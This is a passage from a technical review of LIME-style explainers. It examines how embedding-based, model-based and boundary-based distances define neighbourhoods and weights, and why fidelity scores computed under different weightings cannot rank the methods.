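With 11 clusters, ITL-LIME scores below four of the six competing methods, and with 25 it scores slightly below ordinary LIME. Raza and colleagues call the method reasonably robust to the number of clusters, but these figures suggest it is less robust than that. They chose 15 clusters fairly, using silhouette analysis, which measures how well separated the clusters are and does not use the fidelity scores. They chose the ratio of target to source records by trial and don't say which instances they used. If those included the 40 test instances, ITL-LIME had an advantage over the other methods. The ablation may also favour the encoder, because the default weights might work best with a different ratio.

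Raza and colleagues leave the running time to future work. Training a network for each explanation is likely to take much longer than LIME's weighting, which needs only a distance calculation. ITL-LIME makes fewer queries if its neighbourhoods are smaller than LIME's default of 5,000. This helps when the black box is slow or charges per query, but an SVM or a small network can process thousands almost instantly.

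ITL-LIME also needs access to the source records, which is a drawback for a method meant for settings where privacy rules restrict data. In *TransLIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2026) expose less of the source data by transferring explanations of representative source records to the target. They report better explanations on small tables. In their abstract, they attribute the improvement to the transferred explanations and don't mention a contrastive encoder.

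## Sentence embeddings as weights in text explanations

ITL-LIME trains a new encoder for every explanation. For text, that step can be skipped because encoders already trained on huge collections of sentence pairs are free to download. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used one to weight altered sentences and compared these weights with ones based on word overlap.

### From two texts to one distance

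The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 splits a text into words and word fragments and gives each piece a vector that depends on its context. It averages these into a single vector of 768 numbers and scales that vector to length 1. The distance D between two texts can then be 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

Hugging Face's model card for *all-mpnet-base-v2* confirms that the model was trained contrastively, following the InfoNCE recipe on sentence pairs with a batch size of 1,024. The card describes no projection head, so training adjusted the same similarity that LIME-LLM uses. This avoids the ambiguity in ITL-LIME's distances, which come from a layer before the one the loss is applied to.

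The training data contain 1.17 billion examples. About 62% are Reddit comments, and many of the rest pair a question with its answer or a paper's title with its abstract. The texts in these pairs share a topic but don't necessarily mean the same thing. The collections most relevant to negation contain sentences that people wrote to follow from or contradict a given sentence. They supply 277,230 examples, or 0.02% of the total. Their influence may be larger than that share, because training sampled the collections at different rates.

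An encoder's strengths depend on the pairs it was trained on. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, LaBSE works well for finding translations but less well for judging the similarity of sentences that aren't translations of each other.

### How LIME-LLM makes and weights its neighbours

LIME might shorten "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", which is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. LIME-LLM has a language model write fluent neighbours instead:

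1. Choose which words of the original to keep.
2. Ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps, leaving the kept words unchanged. In ten neighbours the new words should preserve the predicted class, and in another ten they should change it.
3. Query the black box, a BERT classifier, for each of the 20 neighbours.
4. Weight each neighbour by the average of two cosine similarities to the original, one between word counts and one between embeddings.
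5. Fit a linear surrogate to the lists of kept and replaced words.

The coefficients are harder to interpret than LIME's. If the language model replaces "movie" with "disaster" and the prediction changes, the surrogate attributes the change to the removal of "movie", even though "disaster" caused it.

Step 4 uses the similarities directly as weights, without an exponential kernel. If a neighbour replaces s of d distinct words with new ones, its word-overlap similarity is 1 − s/d, so the weight falls linearly with s. The table shows this for a ten-word sentence. The embedding similarities in it are invented, assuming that fluent neighbours stay fairly close in topic. The last column applies LIME's kernel, at its default width of 0.25, to the overlap similarity.

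| Words replaced | Overlap | Embedding | Average | Overlap with LIME's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Effective sample size, with five neighbours of each kind | 17.6 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 11.1 |

LIME-LLM's three weighting options all give neighbours nearly equal weight. Under plain overlap, a neighbour with one new word counts three times as much as one with seven, compared with 47 times as much under LIME's kernel. Replacing one nearly even set of weights with another can't change the surrogate much. Embedding weights are also the most even of the three here, so comparing them with overlap weights would change both the distance measure and how even the weights are.

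The small number of neighbours further reduces the effect of the weights. For a text with 20 distinct words, the surrogate has 20 coefficients and an intercept, so without a penalty it could usually fit all 20 neighbours exactly, and the weights would then have no effect. LIME-LLM includes a penalty, so the weights keep some influence.

### The comparison of weights

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly: 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, 50 film-review sentences from SST-2, and 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. People marked the words that justified each label. The score is the ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a marked word gets a higher coefficient than an unmarked one.

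| Dataset | Standard LIME | LIME-LLM, overlap weights | LIME-LLM, embedding weights | LIME-LLM, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.255 | 0.622 | 0.587 | 0.598 |
| SST-2 | 0.510 | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | 0.336 | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.626 |

Embedding weights scored 0.042 higher than overlap weights on SST-2, but 0.035 lower on CoLA and 0.012 lower on HateXplain. Averaging the two weights gave the highest score only on HateXplain. The table does not support Mihaila and colleagues' claim that averaging "consistently improves fidelity". Across the three datasets, the averaged weights have a mean score of 0.635, compared with 0.629 for overlap alone and 0.628 for embeddings alone.

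Differences this small could easily be noise. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across texts, its average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing the weights text by text would be more precise, but Mihaila and colleagues report only the overall scores. They also don't say whether all three versions used the same generated neighbours. If the language model wrote new ones for each version, part of each gap comes from differences between the neighbours.

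The choice of language model affected the scores more than the choice of weights did. When GPT-4.1 generated the neighbours and the average weights stayed the same, the SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578. With Gemini 3 Flash, the CoLA score fell from 0.598 to 0.544, but the HateXplain score rose from 0.626 to 0.659.

None of these scores measures fidelity, because a classifier may rely on words that people would never mark. The marks are also uncertain. Annotator agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84 for SST-2, 0.64 for CoLA and 0.46 for HateXplain. According to an appendix, the annotators for SST-2 and CoLA verified highlights produced by a language model, which could favour an explainer whose neighbours also come from a language model.

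### The larger gain over LIME

LIME-LLM's lead over standard LIME is much bigger, between 0.17 and 0.34, but little of it can come from the embeddings. With overlap weights alone, LIME-LLM already leads by 0.145 on SST-2, 0.275 on HateXplain and 0.367 on CoLA. Adding the embeddings raises the lead by 0.026 on SST-2 and 0.015 on HateXplain, and lowers it by 0.024 on CoLA.

LIME's own scores are suspicious. Mihaila and colleagues explain the CoLA result by saying that broken sentences provide no signal, but coefficients without signal would score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, with little variation over 30 random seeds, which means it separated marked from unmarked words quite well but ranked them in the wrong order.

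Reversed signs would produce this pattern. LIME's text software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In the usual numbering, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. None of the CoLA or HateXplain test texts belongs to class 1, but about half of the SST-2 texts do, which would fit the score near 0.5 there. Reversing the signs would change LIME's scores to 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's. Mihaila and colleagues don't report which class LIME explained, so this is a guess, though an easy one to check.

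They also give LIME's kernel width as 0.75, which isn't the default for text. If they passed that value to LIME's text software, which multiplies distances by 100, a 20-word text missing one word would have a weight of 0.003, and one missing two words would have a weight of almost zero.

### Negation and grammar

Changing a single word can reverse a prediction while barely moving the embedding. Random training batches rarely require an encoder such as all-mpnet-base-v2 to separate a sentence from its negation. Averaging over the word pieces also dilutes the effect of one changed word, more so in longer texts.

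This is sometimes harmless, since the surrogate needs copies without "not" to estimate that word's own effect. It is harmful when a new "not" reverses the effect of other words. Suppose the instance is "the film was very good", with a positive score of 0.9, and the language model replaces "very" with "not" and "good" with "bad". The scores and embedding weights below are invented.

| Neighbour | Positive score | Overlap weight | Encoder that ignores negation | Encoder that registers negation |
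|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was very good | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the film was very bad | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| the film was not good | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| the film was not bad | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Coefficient for "good" | | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

In the original sentence, replacing "good" with "bad" lowers the score by 0.8. All three surrogates underestimate this drop because "good" has the opposite effect after "not". The encoder that ignores negation does worst, slightly worse than a simple count of shared words.

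Grammar poses a similar problem. Changing "the dogs barks" to "the dogs bark" should reverse the output of a classifier that detects ungrammatical sentences, but it preserves the meaning and probably most of the embedding. Changing it to "the cats barks" instead keeps the error and alters the meaning more. The similarity measured by an encoder trained on meaning is therefore largely unrelated to this classifier's task. In LIME-LLM, embedding weights trailed overlap weights by the most on the grammaticality dataset CoLA, which is consistent with this explanation, but the gap of 0.035 is too small to be strong evidence.

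### Word mover's distance

An older way to build meaning into a text distance uses vectors for single words. Word mover's distance treats each text as a collection of words with equal shares and finds the cheapest way to turn one collection into the other:

D = min over T of Σ T_kl · d(w_k, w_l)

Here T_kl is the share moved from word k of one text to word l of the other, and d is the distance between their vectors. Replacing "film" with "movie" adds little to the distance between the texts, while replacing it with "invoice" adds more. Word order has no effect, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of zero.

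If one of a text's n different words is deleted, its share has to spread evenly over the rest, so D is 1/n times the average distance from that word's vector to the others. Unlike LIME's default, D depends on which word is deleted, but this distance need not be related to the word's effect on the prediction.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) uses this distance to explain language models that generate text. gSMILE extends SMILE, a method similar to LIME that uses statistical distances. It alters the prompt, measures how far each new reply is from the original, and fits a linear surrogate to those measurements, with weights of exp(−(D/σ)²). One experiment with GPT-3.5 varies the distance used in the weights but keeps the same distance measure for the replies. The table gives R², computed with the proximity weights.

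| Surrogate | Distance between replies | Cosine weights | Word mover's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Word mover's | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Linear regression | Cosine | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian ridge | Word mover's | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Bayesian ridge | Cosine | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Word mover's weights give a higher R² in every row, but each R² is calculated with the weights being tested, so the scores don't share a common scale. In the top row, which is the combination gSMILE adopts, the surrogate's weighted mean squared error rose from 0.022 to 0.039 and its unweighted error from 0.039 to 0.061. R² still rose because it measures error relative to the variation in the weighted outputs, which was about 3.6 times as large under the new weights. Both errors fell in the other three rows, but the lower unweighted error may only mean that the new weights were more even, since equal weights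 minimise that error for a linear regression.

The top result is also identical to one reported elsewhere in the paper for a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", with 32 altered versions. With 64 versions, R² fell from 0.71 to 0.34, a bigger change than any in the table. A single six-word prompt is not enough evidence to rank the distances. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) repeats the comparison with the same figures and applies the same weights to prompts for image-editing models.

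### Image encoders

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) made the same substitution for photographs in *ConceptSMILE*, which explains how two systems detect lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in 40 photographs of the retina. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines regions of medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about them. The researchers split each photograph into about seven patches, made 50 copies with some patches blacked out, and weighted each copy by its distance from the original in the embeddings of DINOv2, an image encoder.

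DINOv2 isn't strictly contrastive. Like SimCLR, it learns from altered copies of unlabelled photographs, but it trains one network to match another's output instead of using the InfoNCE loss.

Mollapour and colleagues compared cosine distance with Wasserstein distance, the general form of word mover's distance, on the same embeddings. With boosted trees as the surrogate, switching from cosine to Wasserstein raised R² from 0.65 to 0.85 for MedSAM but left it at 0.51 for the vision-language model. They didn't test pixel distances or a count of hidden patches, so their results can't establish whether the encoder helped. They also don't explain how they applied Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions, to single vectors. If they compared the two sets of coordinate values, they ignored which coordinate held which value, and two different embeddings could have a distance of zero.

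A contrastive version would need little new software. The library that distributes all-mpnet-base-v2 also offers CLIP, which was trained on matched images and captions, and can load encoders for audio. The missing control, which would weight the same blacked-out copies by the number of hidden patches, is equally simple.

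## Whether closeness should follow the data or the model being explained

ITL-LIME, LIME-LLM and ConceptSMILE compute embedding distances with encoders that never query the black box. Those distances reflect which inputs are alike in some collection of data. A surrogate, however, needs neighbours on which the black box follows roughly the same rule as it does at the instance, and inputs that are alike in the data don't always meet that condition. Some researchers have therefore measured closeness using the black box's internal layers, predictions or decision boundary.

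### When data and model agree

The two kinds of closeness agree when the black box relies only on what the embedding preserves. Suppose that f(x) = h(e(x)), where e is the encoder and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ‖e(x) − e(z)‖

and inputs with nearby embeddings have similar outputs. The guarantee fails if the encoder drops something that the black box uses.

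The harm depends on what the dropped feature does. The newsgroup classifier in the original LIME paper relied on the header word "Posting". Removing that word would probably barely change the output of an encoder trained on meaning, so copies with and without it would both get high weights. The surrogate needs both kinds of copy to measure the word's effect, and the explanation would show that the classifier relies on it.

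Dropping a feature distorts the explanation more when that feature changes the effects of other features, as the group did in the earlier worked example, because the surrogate then averages two different rules.

An encoder can also separate inputs that the black box treats alike, such as breeds of dog when the black box only distinguishes animals from vehicles. This lowers the effective sample size and makes the coefficients noisier, but it doesn't cause the explanation to blend the black box's different rules.

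Similar outputs are not enough to define closeness, either. In the loan model described earlier, only applicants with high income and high debt get an output of 0.8. If only applicants with outputs near 0.8 counted as neighbours, they would all have high debt, and the surrogate could not estimate its effect. Good neighbours include inputs with different outputs, provided that the features affect the output in the same way.

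### Distances learned from the data

Few variants of LIME change the proximity weights. A survey by Knab and colleagues, which predates ITL-LIME, lists 48 variants. Of these, 31 change how the method generates neighbours and only eight change the weighting, several of them just by adjusting the kernel. ALIME is the only one of the eight that measures distance in a learned embedding.

Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, describe the method as follows:

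1. Train a denoising autoencoder on the black box's training data. It receives records with a little Gaussian noise added and learns to output the clean versions.
2. Draw a large pool of artificial records from a Gaussian distribution, and compute their embeddings in advance.
3. For each instance, keep only the records with the nearest embeddings.
4. Give each of these a weight of exp(−distance), and fit a ridge regression.

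Tan and colleagues' later summary of ALIME differs on the sampling and the penalty.

Like a contrastive encoder, the autoencoder learns to ignore small changes. But its training doesn't push different records apart, and it has to keep enough information to rebuild every column, including columns the black box doesn't use.

Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on records of 699 breast-cancer patients, 155 hepatitis patients and 583 liver patients. The black-box model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 30 units. On all three datasets, ALIME had a higher average R² than LIME and a smaller error at the instance being explained. Its coefficients also varied less over ten runs, although that test used a single randomly chosen instance.

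The pool and the cut-off changed along with the distance, so the results don't isolate the autoencoder's effect. The comparison also used an unusual version of LIME, which applied exp(−distance) to raw distances without the software's kernel width. In a standardized table with 20 columns, a random record is typically about 6.3 from the instance, which gives it a weight of about 0.002. With weights that small, the ridge penalty can shrink the coefficients heavily, so a weak baseline may explain part of ALIME's lead.

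A distance can also be computed from the data without a neural network. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes two such methods from 2019. LEAP finds the main directions in which the data vary around the instance, then samples and measures distance only along those directions. PALEX weights a neighbour by how often it appears with the instance in patterns frequent in the training data.

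Other methods use a learned space to generate the neighbours as well as to weight them. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIME-ATT as a comparison for its own method. LIME-ATT uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn any such list back into an image. It draws random lists, decodes them into images and queries the black box on those images. It then weights each image by the distance between its list and that of the instance being explained, using LIME's default kernel width for tabular data. The surrogate's features are attributes that people have labelled, such as "smiling".

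LIME-ATT fitted poorly, with an average R² of 21.7% on 50 computer-drawn flowers and 32.7% on 30 photographs of celebrities. Neighbours spread over the whole dataset and a wide kernel are more likely to be the main causes than the learned space. Five known numbers, such as petal length and colour, determined each flower. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues gave LIME those numbers directly, its R² rose only to 33.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because LIME was then explaining the true classes instead of a network's probabilities. Still, if a perfect description of the flowers left two thirds of the variation unexplained, a better encoder would not have helped much.

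The experiment also measured how well the autoencoder preserved the information the classifier used. With ordinary training, only 74% of the test flower images kept their predicted class after the autoencoder compressed and rebuilt them. Vlassopoulos and colleagues then checked the autoencoder after every pass through the data and kept the version that best preserved the classifier's probabilities, which raised the figure to 90%. They had first tried adding this goal to the training loss, but that made the latent space less linear. They explained only images that kept their class, so their scores exclude the images for which the autoencoder lost the most information.

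One compromise between following the data and following the model is to train several encoders on the data and use the black box to help choose among them. A contrastive encoder has no decoder, so the choice can't rely on reconstructed inputs. Instead, one could train a small model to predict the black box's output from each encoder's embeddings, and keep the encoder that allows the best predictions. If all the predictions are poor, the embeddings have probably lost something that the black box uses.

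*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) presents ABELE, which uses no proximity weights. Its autoencoder includes a discriminator, a network that rejects unrealistic points. A genetic algorithm generates latent points, some with the same predicted class as the instance and some with a different one. The decoder turns these into images for the black box to label, and a decision tree serves as the surrogate. Since people can't interpret the latent features the tree splits on, ABELE shows example images and a map of the pixels that can change without changing the class.

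In tests on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, ABELE's surrogate was more faithful than LIME's for random forests and slightly less faithful for deep networks. Its fidelity varied much less from image to image than LIME's. The method works only on images and depends on accurate decoding. On CIFAR-10, the typical error in a rebuilt image was 20 on training images but 45 on test images, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, so many of the images the black box labelled must have looked quite different from real photographs.

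### Distances inside the black box

A neural network already contains a representation of its inputs that suits its task. LioNets, which Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *LIONETS*, extended from their earlier work, uses the penultimate layer, the last one before the output:

1. Run the instance through the network and record the penultimate layer's values.
2. Make neighbours of this list by adding Gaussian noise, first to one value at a time and then to several.
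3. Turn each neighbour back into an input with a decoder trained for this network.
4. Query the network for its output on each decoded input.
5. Weight the neighbours by their closeness to the instance in the penultimate layer, and fit a ridge regression to the decoded inputs.

Mollas and colleagues compared distances in the input space and the penultimate layer of a toy network with six inputs and four penultimate units. One LIME neighbour was 0.38 from the instance in the input space, mainly because one feature had risen from 0 to 0.35, but only 0.01 from it in the penultimate layer. They argue that such cases distort the neighbourhood, but accept that individual examples may be useful. This one is useful because it gives the surrogate evidence that a large change in the feature made almost no difference.

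Distance in the network's penultimate layer limits how much the scores of two inputs can differ, a guarantee that a contrastive encoder lacks. If u is the list of penultimate values, the network's raw score is w·u + b, so the scores of two inputs differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between their lists.

However, this guarantee applies only to outputs, not to slopes. Suppose the penultimate layer has one unit, which computes a² from an input a. The distance between the inputs 1 and −1 in that layer is then zero, although the slope is 2 at a = 1 and −2 at a = −1. A surrogate explaining the instance a = 1 would get a slope of 0 if it gave equal weight to matching neighbours on both sides of zero. Ordinary input distance would work better, as would any encoder that kept 1 and −1 apart.

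The table shows each surrogate's prediction error and the share of features whose importance is untruthful. A feature's importance is untruthful if changing the feature doesn't change the output as the explanation implies.

| Task | LIME error | LioNets error | LIME untruthful | LioNets untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 0.0130 | 0.0001 | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Hate speech | 0.0260 | 0.0021 | 46.3% | 48.5% |
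| Time series, two classes | 0.0651 | 0.0014 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Time series, numerical output | 0.0488 | 0.0162 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

LioNets' errors were 3 to 200 times smaller, but its importances were more truthful in only two of the four tasks. Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input value by the network's gradient and needs no surrogate, had fewer untruthful importances than either method in all three tasks where it had results. Mollas and colleagues probably measured each surrogate's error on its own neighbours, and a surrogate can fit decoded neighbours closely without weighting the features correctly.

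LioNets works only for neural networks whose internals are accessible, so it can't explain a random forest or a model available only through a commercial interface. It also needs a separate decoder for each network. Mollas and colleagues found decoders easy to build for word-frequency scores and time series, but much harder for text represented as word embeddings.

### Neighbours chosen by predictions

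*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018) presents MAPLE, which measures closeness with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the training records into leaves and predicts one value per leaf. Following the earlier method SILO, MAPLE weights each record by how often it lands in the same leaf as the instance being explained. It then selects the features with the highest importance scores in the forest and fits a weighted linear regression on them.

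To explain a black box, MAPLE trains its forest to predict the black box's outputs. The trees tend not to split on columns that don't affect those outputs, so MAPLE largely avoids the problem of irrelevant columns. It needs training records but no access to the black box's internals.

As in the loan example, its weakness is that records with very different outputs tend to land in different leaves. Results from Vlassopoulos and colleagues are consistent with this. On a table of heart-rhythm data, MAPLE's R² was 94.7% and LIME's was 61.1%, each measured on its own sample. They then moved each record in the direction of the surrogate's coefficients until its predicted class changed. The average distance needed was 8.9 with MAPLE's coefficients and 2.9 with LIME's. On breast-cancer data, following MAPLE's coefficients never changed the class for 29% of the records.

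Yoon, Arik and Pfister (2022), in *LIMIS*, train a neural network to choose the neighbours. It takes the instance, a training record and the black box's output for that record, and returns the probability of selecting the record. During training, the method selects records at random with these probabilities, fits a surrogate to them and checks its output at the instance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to reduce

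(surrogate's error at the instance) + λ · (share of records selected)

where λ sets the penalty for using many records. Afterwards, the probabilities serve directly as weights.

The table gives each method's fidelity for boosted-tree models trained with XGBoost. The score uses the R² formula to compare the surrogates with the black box across test instances.

| Dataset | LIME | SILO | MAPLE | LIMIS |
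|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog feedback | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Facebook comments | 0.22 | −0.43 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| News popularity | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Adult income | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Weather | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

LIMIS had the best score in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and black box, though often by a small margin. The score depends only on each surrogate's output at the instance it explains, which is also what LIMIS trains on. A surrogate with the right output there would get a perfect score even if its coefficients were all zero.

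Yoon and colleagues therefore also tested the coefficients on artificial data with 11 independent columns. In the simplest case, the output was X₁ + 2X₂ when X₁₀ was negative and X₃ + 2X₄ otherwise. Averaging the two rules gives coefficients 1.58 away from the correct ones. LIME did no better than that, with an average error above 1.6. LIMIS's error was 0.16 with 2,000 records and 0.55 with 500.

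This is the clearest case against relying on the data alone. X₁₀ has the same distribution as every other column and is independent of them all, so no encoder trained only on the inputs could learn its role. The forest-based methods also did worse than LIMIS because X₁₀ affects the output only in combination with other columns, and Yoon and colleagues argue that trees built to predict the output tend to miss it for that reason.

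LIMIS needs only queries and data, so it works for any kind of black box. Training on 600,000 records took less than five hours on one graphics processor, and each explanation took under ten seconds, compared with about 30 for LIME. Both LIMIS and MAPLE fit their surrogates to training records. Shankaranarayana and Runje point out that a black box may have memorised those records, which would make its outputs on them a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones.

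### Neighbours at the decision boundary

For a classifier, another option is to explain where the predicted class changes. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed why LIME can miss this. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents and used LIME to explain its predictions for three points. The forest's boundary had a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines were nearly parallel, following the overall division between the crescents. For one point, the line sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped downwards.

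Laugel and colleagues propose a method with three steps:

1. Search outwards from the instance in growing spheres until the black box's predicted class changes.
2. Draw neighbours evenly from a ball around the point where it changed.
3. Fit the surrogate to these neighbours without proximity weights.

They compared it with LIME and with a version of LIME with a narrower kernel tuned for each dataset. They scored all three methods by the surrogate's AUC in a small ball around the instance.

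| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Boundary-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel closed most of the gap on the half-moons data but helped little or not at all on the real tables, which have more columns. Moving the sampling to the boundary raised the score by 0.10 to 0.18 over ordinary LIME.

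Vlassopoulos and colleagues combine this idea with a learned space. Their method draws straight lines in the latent space from the instance to nearby training records of the other class, finds where the class changes on each line, and samples around the closest such point. On the flower images, they measured the cosine similarity between the coefficients and whichever of the two linear rules defining the classes matched better. With the same autoencoder, LIME-ATT scored 0.72 and the boundary method 0.93. Giving LIME the five true numbers instead of a learned space raised its score only to 0.77. Where to sample therefore mattered more than the quality of the space, although this score favours a method designed to find the boundary.

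*ABLE* generates each neighbour by adding a little noise to the instance. It then runs an adversarial attack on the neighbour, searching for the smallest change that flips the predicted class. A second attack starts from the flipped point and returns to the original class. The two resulting points lie close to the decision boundary, on opposite sides. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to 150 such pairs.

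One of ABLE's four versions had the highest R² in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. The versions averaged between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. Part of this gap may exist because each method was tested on points from its own kind of neighbourhood, and ABLE's points were within 0.2 of the instance. Widening that radius to 1 lowered ABLE's average only from 0.91 to 0.89, but in a table with 30 columns LIME's neighbours are typically much farther away than 1.

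Three of the four versions need the network's gradients. The fastest took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per explanation, about the same as LIME or up to twice as long. The fourth only queries the black box, so it remains model-independent, but it took 2 to 4 seconds and had the lowest average R².

Boundary methods don't apply to black boxes with numerical outputs, and they serve a different purpose from LIME. Vlassopoulos and colleagues give the example of a refused mortgage applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, not what would have moved the probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61. But when a model gives a patient a 99% risk, the nearest boundary point may describe a very different patient. For one person in a heart-disease dataset, the number of major vessels strongly raised the predicted risk according to the boundary method, but strongly lowered it according to LIME.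 Both could be correct, since the boundary method describes the model at the boundary and LIME describes it in the area around the patient.

Even methods that look for the nearest point on the model's decision boundary need a distance to find it, and Laugel and colleagues use Euclidean distance. A contrastive encoder could help by ranking candidate points on the other side of the boundary, which would favour realistic alternatives over ones that are numerically close but implausible.

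### What a model-based neighbourhood can hide

A neighbourhood taken from the black box can reproduce its mistakes. Suppose the earlier classifier that recognised wolves by snow outputs 0.9 for any photograph with snow and 0.1 for any without, and the instance to be explained is a husky in snow. The neighbours are 25 photographs with snow and 25 without, with wolves and huskies equally common in each group, and the surrogate has a feature for snow.

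With equal weights and LIME's default penalty of 1, the coefficient for snow is 0.74. In the classifier's last layer, photographs without snow would be far from the instance. If they were three kernel widths away, their weights would be 0.01 and the coefficient would fall to 0.16. A strict cut-off would remove them altogether, so the surrogate could no longer estimate the effect of snow, and the explanation would omit the fault that someone auditing the classifier most needs to find.

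In this example, dropping the penalty would restore the coefficient to 0.8 because the rule is exactly linear, but it would not help after a cut-off. An encoder trained on other photographs might also group snowy scenes, but its training does not tie it to this classifier's mistake, so it is more likely to keep huskies without snow in the neighbourhood.

Poyiadzi and colleagues compared how six methods choose and weight their neighbours and found no consensus on what "local" means. They argue that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. In their example of a refused loan, the customer may want to know how accepted applicants differ, while a regulator looks for discrimination. Boundary-based neighbours suit the customer's question. The regulator needs neighbours who differ in the protected attribute, even when the model treats such people as far apart. A distance learned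 from the data is more likely to provide them if its training pairs don't separate people by that attribute.

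## How to compare fidelity when the neighbourhood changes

A fidelity score usually can't rank explanations from different neighbourhoods, so it can't settle which distance to use. The proximity weights are used both to fit an explanation and to compute its score, so changing them also changes how the explanation is tested.

### Why each weighting wins its own test

Take one set of neighbours and two sets of proximity weights, a and b. The error of a surrogate g under the weights a is

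E_a(g) = Σ a_i · (f(z_i) − g(z_i))² / Σ a_i

and E_b(g) is the same with b in place of a. Let g_a be the linear surrogate with the lowest possible E_a, which is what LIME finds when it uses the weights a without a penalty. Let g_b be the linear surrogate with the lowest possible E_b. No linear surrogate can beat g_a on E_a, and g_b is a linear surrogate, so

E_a(g_a) ≤ E_a(g_b), and likewise E_b(g_b) ≤ E_b(g_a)

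Each surrogate has the lowest weighted error, or ties for it, under the weights used to fit it. This holds for any weights, even random ones. It also holds for weighted R², because R² divides the error by the weighted variance of the black box's outputs, which doesn't depend on the surrogate. With a ridge penalty, the guarantee covers only the sum of error and penalty.

Leaving the weights out of the fidelity score doesn't make the comparison fair. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute R² on the generated neighbours without weights, and on those neighbours a surrogate fitted with equal weights always scores at least as high as one fitted with proximity weights.

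The gSMILE experiment compared E_a(g_a) with E_b(g_b), both expressed as R². These are different quantities, and the smaller one may belong to the worse explanation. Suppose a black box has one feature and outputs 0.5 for an instance at 0, which has eight neighbours.

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

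One weighting gives the four nearest neighbours a weight of 1 and the others 0. Another, from a very bad encoder, does the reverse. The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of each surrogate on both groups.

| Surrogate | Slope | RMSE on near neighbours | RMSE on far neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to near neighbours | 0.22 | 0.063 | 0.970 |
| Fitted to far neighbours | 0.006 | 0.567 | 0.002 |

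If each surrogate is scored only on its own neighbours, the bad encoder's error is 28 times smaller, but only because the black box is nearly flat where that encoder puts the weight. The slope of its surrogate implies that the feature hardly matters, even though the black box's output rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the feature goes from −1 to 1.

A similar effect probably explains some results in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. One method it tests is LEMON (2023, unrelated to Qin and colleagues' method of the same name), which fits a linear surrogate to points sampled close to the instance. The table gives LEMON's RMSE for two naive Bayes classifiers.

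| Kernel width | Liver patients | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| 1.0 | 0.079 | 0.263 |
| 4.0 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Test points spread out as the width grows, so fidelity at different widths is measured on different points. A straight line seems to imitate the liver classifier about 100 times better at a width of 4 than at 0.3. But with 11 columns, a width of 4 puts a typical test point about 13 units from the patient, probably far outside the data, where a naive Bayes model is almost certain of one class. A constant would fit well there, but a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from it. Comparing different methods at the same width is safer because they are tested on the same points.

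### What each measure can show

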